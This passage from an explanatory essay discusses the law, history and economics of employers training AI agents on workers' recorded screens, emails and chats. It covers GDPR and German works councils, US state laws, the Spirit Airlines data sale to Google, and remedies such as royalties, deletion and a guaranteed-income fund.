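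Employers can instead rely on "legitimate interests". The employer must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and make sure that the interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. Automating invoices is a lawful interest, but it is much more doubtful that the firm needs to record every keystroke all day, since it could record only volunteers, or a single program for a few weeks. An employee can also object, and the employer must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Health data needs a further justification, so a pharmacist's screen is harder to record lawfully than a drawing program.

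The GDPR also limits the reuse of old data. An employer that collected emails to run its business can use them for another purpose without new consent only if that purpose is compatible with the original one or a specific law allows it. Compatibility depends on factors such as how closely the purposes are linked, what people would reasonably expect, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect them and what safeguards apply. An accountant who emailed a site manager in 2019 probably did not expect the email to be used to train an AI agent, which weighs against compatibility.

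Platformer wrote that European privacy law and worker protections prevent the kind of tracking that Meta introduced in the United States. The GDPR does not ban such tracking outright, but an employer would have to justify it, and a program that records everything with no way to opt out would be very hard to defend.

Under section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer also needs the agreement of the works council, a body that employees elect, before it introduces technology designed to monitor their behaviour or performance. German courts apply the rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so an employer that promised to use recordings only to train AI would still need the council's agreement. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides, so the council can delay a project and win conditions but can't always stop it. Workplaces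 whose staff haven't elected a council don't have this protection.

### American law

Section 52-c of New York's Civil Rights Law requires private employers to tell new employees in writing if they monitor email, internet use or phone calls, and to get the employee's acknowledgement. The acknowledgement confirms only that the employee knows about the monitoring, and the law doesn't require her consent. The employer also doesn't have to tell her that it will use the records to train AI.

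California goes further, with a consumer privacy law that has covered employees' data at larger businesses since 2023. According to *AI and Captured Capital*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal Forum (Ajunwa, 2025), the law lets workers find out what their employer collects, see it, ask for corrections or deletion, limit the use of sensitive information, and opt out of the sale or sharing of their data. However, opting out of a sale doesn't stop an employer from training its own model, and the law doesn't treat properly de-identified data as personal information.

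California's rules on automated decisions, in force since January 2026, require a business to assess the risks before it uses personal information to train a system for significant decisions about people, such as hiring, lending or medical care. An agent that approves invoices probably falls outside that rule, because it makes decisions about charges and not about people's jobs or loans. Recordings that contain sensitive information may still require an assessment. The employer would then have to weigh the risks and write them down, but the assessment doesn't give the accountant a veto.

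Most American laws and bills of 2026 concern AI that manages people, rather than AI that learns from them. Tech Times UK's *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws on Firings* (2026) lists limits on automated firings, restroom surveillance and the collection of neural data, along with a duty to disclose some AI-driven layoffs. A New Jersey bill would stop employers from using AI to monitor staff outside working hours, according to the union campaign FAIR Act NJ. New York's legislature passed a bill that would make private employers report how AI affects their workforce, and in August its supporters were still urging the governor to sign it, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

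### The sale of Spirit Airlines' records

The first large legal fight over training on staff records arose from the bankruptcy of Spirit Airlines, a US budget carrier that shut down in May 2026 and auctioned its internal data. The lot contained about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. It also included more than 175,000 employee records and about 30 million lines of code, but not the airline's 97.5 million passenger profiles, according to George Washington University's *Google Buys Spirit Airlines Data to Boost AI Capabilities* (2026). Google won with a bid of $10 million. Mercor, which hires experts to train AI, came second, bidding $2.5 million less, according to CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction*.

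An investment banker for Spirit told the court that the data contained no personally identifiable information, and the sale terms prohibited the buyer from trying to identify anyone, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026). The flight attendants' union objected that the privacy terms relied on consumer law, although most of the sensitive material concerned employees. The union said the employee data is "far more confidential than the customer data, yet receives far ...", according to SiliconANGLE.

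The union withdrew its objection on 9 November after Google agreed to leave out health and medical data, alcohol and drug test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identification documents. An independent assessor, chosen together with the union, will review the de-identified data. Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November and found that the procedures complied with data protection law (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*).

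The ruling leaves open whether employees can stop a sale like this one, because the unions had dropped their objections by the time Lane approved the sale. De-identification may fail. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a privacy company, told Smalley that whenever someone copies, licenses or steals such a dataset, somebody finds a way to connect the data points.

De-identification also doesn't protect workers from competition with the resulting agent. A model can learn how Spirit's schedulers found a replacement crew during a storm even if the names are removed from their messages. Spirit's schedulers have already lost their jobs, so the agent would compete mainly with schedulers at other airlines, who had no part in the case.

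Google's interest also gives other employers a reason to keep more worker data. The privacy group EPIC argued in a brief to the court that if this data can be sold as an asset, employers will collect as much as possible and "store it indefinitely". Emails have been used as training data before. Ajunwa recounts that investigators collected emails from the failed energy company Enron, and that these emails later helped train systems such as Apple's Siri and Google's Smart Compose.

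Lawmakers in Washington state have responded with a bill, the Worker Data Privacy Act. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* that it aims to stop employers from using staff emails and chats to train any AI model, and that it would ban the sale of even de-identified records. Its sponsor, Mary Fosse, complained that employers can now treat workers' messages "essentially like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs". The bill had not passed by early December.

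### Who owns know-how

The argument over workers' knowledge is much older than AI. Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer, urged managers in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) to gather their workers' traditional knowledge and reduce it to "rules, laws, and formulae". His best-known example is Schmidt, his name for a labourer who loaded iron at a steelworks. By Taylor's account, which historians have questioned, Schmidt followed instructions about when to lift and when to rest, and his daily output nearly quadrupled, from 12.5 tons to 47.5. His daily pay rose by about 60%, from $1.15 to $1.85. Taylor regarded this as a gain for both sides.

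Harry Braverman, a former metalworker, thought the change in who held the knowledge mattered more. He argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that once managers had this knowledge, they could separate planning from doing, divide the work among lower-paid workers and control each step. Critics replied that he underestimated workers' resistance and that new technology had made many jobs more skilled.

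Tacit knowledge gave workers some protection against Taylor's method, because his analysts could only write rules for what they understood. Behavioural cloning doesn't need anyone to understand the work. An employer could therefore use it to acquire knowledge that Taylor's analysts could not have written down, but only if work traces capture an expert's judgment as well as their visible actions.

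Ajunwa applies a related worry to AI. She calls the data that firms take from workers "captured capital" because workers give it up under some coercion, as part of getting or keeping a job, and firms can then sell it or use it, including to automate the work. Her evidence that firms already collect data to automate work is uneven. For instance, she argues that a wristband Amazon patented to track warehouse workers' hands is meant to produce training data for robots, but a patent shows only what a company might build.

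Ajunwa's case for workers' ownership begins with John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher, who held that people own what they make with their labour. The trace of an accountant's work would not exist without that work, even though the employer may supply the computer. Ajunwa acknowledges that Locke's argument is difficult to apply here, because it requires working out what each person's labour contributed, while this kind of data is mostly valuable in bulk.

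American copyright law seems to favour the employer. A work that an employee prepares within the scope of her job is "made for hire", so the employer is its legal author unless the two agree otherwise. Courts have also required employees hired to solve a problem to hand over patents on their solutions. Ajunwa argues that these doctrines cover finished products, whereas workers' data is an input to production.

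This reply is only partly convincing. An email is a finished piece of writing, so the employer probably owns the copyright in most of the messages that Spirit sold. A log of clicks is closer to what Ajunwa has in mind, but copyright law doesn't protect methods and processes, so it doesn't give the worker ownership of them either. Her stronger argument may be that workers could have a say in how the data is used, whoever owns it. She suggests treating the data as a stake that they have invested in the firm.

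Trade-secret law is more useful for know-how because it distinguishes confidential information from general skill and experience. An accountant who changes jobs generally can't take her firm's confidential supplier list, but she can take her ability to spot a vague charge. Until now, her employer lost that skill when she left. A good enough recording would let the firm keep a working copy of it. Neither copyright nor trade-secret law was written to decide who should benefit from that copy.

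### Bargaining after the recording

An employer normally has to pay an expert for each hour of work. But a recording of her work can be used to train any number of AI agents, each of which can work day and night. So an accountant who is paid fairly for being recorded may still have less bargaining power the next time she asks for a raise.

Suppose losing an expert would cost her firm €40,000 a year in errors and recruitment, and she has bargained for half of that, so she earns €20,000 a year more than she could elsewhere. If an agent trained on her recordings reduces the cost of losing her to €10,000 a year, the same split gives her €5,000. She loses €15,000 a year, and a single payment of €5,000 for the recordings would cover four months of that loss. If the firm sells the agent to its competitors, her next-best job may also pay less.

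Refusing alone wouldn't help her much. Suppose ten accountants do similar work, and recordings of any nine would train the agent equally well. Each can see that the agent will be trained whatever she does, so she may as well take the €5,000. All ten may accept, even though they would be better off if they all refused. This could happen even if each consented freely in the legal sense. Ajunwa draws on the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen to argue similarly that data one person gives willingly can harm someone else.

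These losses occur only if the agent can do the difficult part of the job. If it learned only the routine clicks, the accountant would spend more of her week on doubtful invoices, where her judgment matters, and losing her might hurt the firm more than before. Recordings also go out of date as rules, suppliers and auditors change. A firm that needs fresh recordings every year has to keep its experts, who can bargain again each time.

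### The case for employers

Employers can reasonably respond that the firm pays the accountant for her time, supplies the software and the clients, and bears the loss when she approves a false invoice. It also paid for much of her learning. She came to suspect vague charges by working with older colleagues and reviewing the firm's invoices for years, so it is hard to see why she should own all of that knowledge just because she was the last to hold it. Firms have long kept the manuals and files their employees wrote, even after those employees left.

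Recordings of expert work also benefit people other than the experts. In the customer-support study, the least skilled workers gained most from an assistant trained on their colleagues' chats. Patients would benefit if software trained on pathologists' movements found cancers that a tired doctor would miss. A rule that let every recorded person veto such uses could deny those benefits to people who had no say in the decision.

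Training AI has also become a job, and it pays some people well. Token Runner, citing CBS's *60 Minutes*, reports that typical trainers earn $20 to $200 an hour. Mercor advertises $60 to $180 an hour for finance experts and says it pays out more than $2 million a day. At an average of $100 an hour, that would pay for 20,000 hours of work a day, or about 2,500 full-time workers.

The same programme, broadcast on 4 October 2026, carried separate interviews with people on both sides of the argument. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, said that AI was changing human work and that "evolution is natural". Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, said that companies employ few people in these positions compared with the number they will replace, and called that "the whole point of automation".

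Acemoglu's reasoning is sound for a company that trains AI to save on wages, since it would have no reason to spend more on trainers than the AI saves. But the reasoning doesn't establish what happens to employment overall. Cheaper accounting could lead firms to buy more of it, and some of the people affected will find other work. Foody is right that work has always changed, but it doesn't follow that the people who supply the knowledge should bear the losses.

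Training jobs can also disappear quickly. In September 2025, xAI told at least 500 of its AI tutors that it no longer needed most generalists, but promised to hire more specialists. This is some evidence that AI companies will still pay for expertise, though they may stop once their models have learned it.

### What workers say in surveys

Surveys measure fear of replacement better than they measure views on recording. In a survey of US data workers by the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other workers' jobs, 36% believed they were training it to replace their own, and 54% were concerned about surveillance. The respondents label data and rate answers for a living, so they know what their tasks involve, but they may not know what their clients plan to do with the results. The union may also have reached dissatisfied workers more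 easily than contented ones.

According to figures that FAIR Act NJ cites in support of its bill, most workers in the United States worry about AI at work, and nearly one in three think it may reduce their own job opportunities. These figures don't measure willingness to be recorded, since a worker who worries about AI could still be willing to sell recordings of her work, and one who doesn't could object to having her screen recorded.

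Ajunwa cites a February 2023 poll of 1,000 US business leaders by the website ResumeBuilder.com. In it, 49% said their company used ChatGPT, and 48% of those, or about 24% of the whole sample, said it had already displaced workers. ChatGPT had been public for less than three months and had not learned from those companies' staff records, so even accurate answers would not show the effect of recording employees.

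A better survey would specify the terms of the recording. It could ask accountants whether they would let their employer record their screens for a month to train an agent, and vary between groups the payment, the right to refuse and whether the recordings could be sold. Comparing the groups' answers would show which terms people care about, and whether those who say they agree do so because they expect trouble if they refuse.

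### Remedies

Proposals differ in which of these problems they address.

| Remedy | What it would change | What it would leave unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | A worker could keep her own work out | Her colleagues' recordings could still train the agent |
| One-off payment | The recording would no longer be free | Her later bargaining position |
| Royalty | She would earn for as long as the agent does | How to measure her share |
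| Collective agreement | Workers could refuse or set terms together | Workers without a union, and clients |
| Limits on use and retention | Less risk of leaks, sale and new uses | Job losses from the permitted use |
| Deletion | The stored recording would go | What the model has already learned |

A payment split among many workers may be small for each of them. If Spirit had divided Google's entire $10 million among its employee records, the payment would have been about $57 per record. A royalty could be worth more, but someone would have to decide how much each person contributed. One method is to retrain the model without one person's recordings and measure how much worse it performs. If ten accountants do similar work, leaving out any one of them might make almost no difference, so each would appear to have contributed almost nothing, even though the model learned the work from all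 ten. Paying everyone recorded an equal share avoids this calculation, but a trainee would receive as much as an expert.

Workers also have to know that a company trained a model on their records. Chinese law gives people some rights over their personal information and recognisable voices, but proving that a company trained on a particular employee's data is extremely difficult, according to an AI-generated summary of a Caixin Global story. The summary also mentions a proposal for "data dividends", which would give workers a share of the value their skills create. Few people could claim a dividend unless companies had to keep and disclose a list of their training data.

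Actors have won consent and pay terms through collective bargaining. In January 2024, the US performers' union SAG-AFTRA reached a deal with Replica Studios, which makes artificial voices. According to Ajunwa, performers must agree in writing before the company uses old recordings of their voices, they can keep their voices out of new works, and they earn more as a project uses more of their lines. The union had recently ended a 118-day strike in which AI was a central issue.

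A voice is easier to license than an accountant's judgment, because people can recognise a voice and count the lines spoken. Accountants could still bargain over who gets recorded, for how long and for what purpose. Ajunwa proposes that elected data councils in each firm do this bargaining, somewhat like German works councils. She acknowledges that council members might know little about AI and might settle for quick payment without foreseeing the consequences. In the United States, most office workers have no union to negotiate even these terms, and the patients and suppliers whose information appears on their screens would have no seat on a council.

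Limits on use and retention protect those outsiders better. A firm could agree to train only one named agent on the recordings, delete the raw files after six months, and never sell them or keep them for a future owner. Deleting recordings sooner also reduces what a leak like Meta's can expose. But developers often want to reuse old recordings when they have a better model, and a strict limit would prevent that.

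Deletion works well for a recording and fairly well for a skill file, as long as the firm can find every copy. It works badly for a trained model, because training spreads the influence of each example across millions or billions of numbers, and no one can look up the part that came from the accountant. The sure way to remove her data's influence is to retrain the model without it, which can be very expensive for a large model.

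Developers can prepare for deletion requests by dividing the data into, say, 20 parts and training a separate small model on each. When one person asks for deletion, they then need to retrain only one of the 20 models, though the combined system may perform worse than a single model trained on everything. The benefit shrinks as requests arrive. If 20 people spread at random across the parts ask for deletion in the same month, developers will need to retrain about 13 of the 20 models on average.

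The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that regulators may order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete models trained on users' photos. The threat of such an order gives companies a strong reason to get permission before training.

Deletion offers less to a worker who changes her mind later. A firm may be unable to find one person's recordings, as at Meta. Even if it retrained without the accountant's recordings, the new agent could learn much the same skill from her nine colleagues, so her bargaining position would hardly improve.

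Ajunwa's most ambitious proposal is for governments to tax companies that plan to automate and use the money to pay a guaranteed income to displaced workers around the world. The payments would go through a fund, perhaps run jointly by the World Bank and the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. The scheme would not require tracing data, and it would help the schedulers at other airlines, who would not benefit from consent forms or royalties. Ajunwa concedes that winning support would be hard and that no country yet offers a good model to copy. The scheme also would not help the patient whose blood results appeared on the pharmacist's screen.
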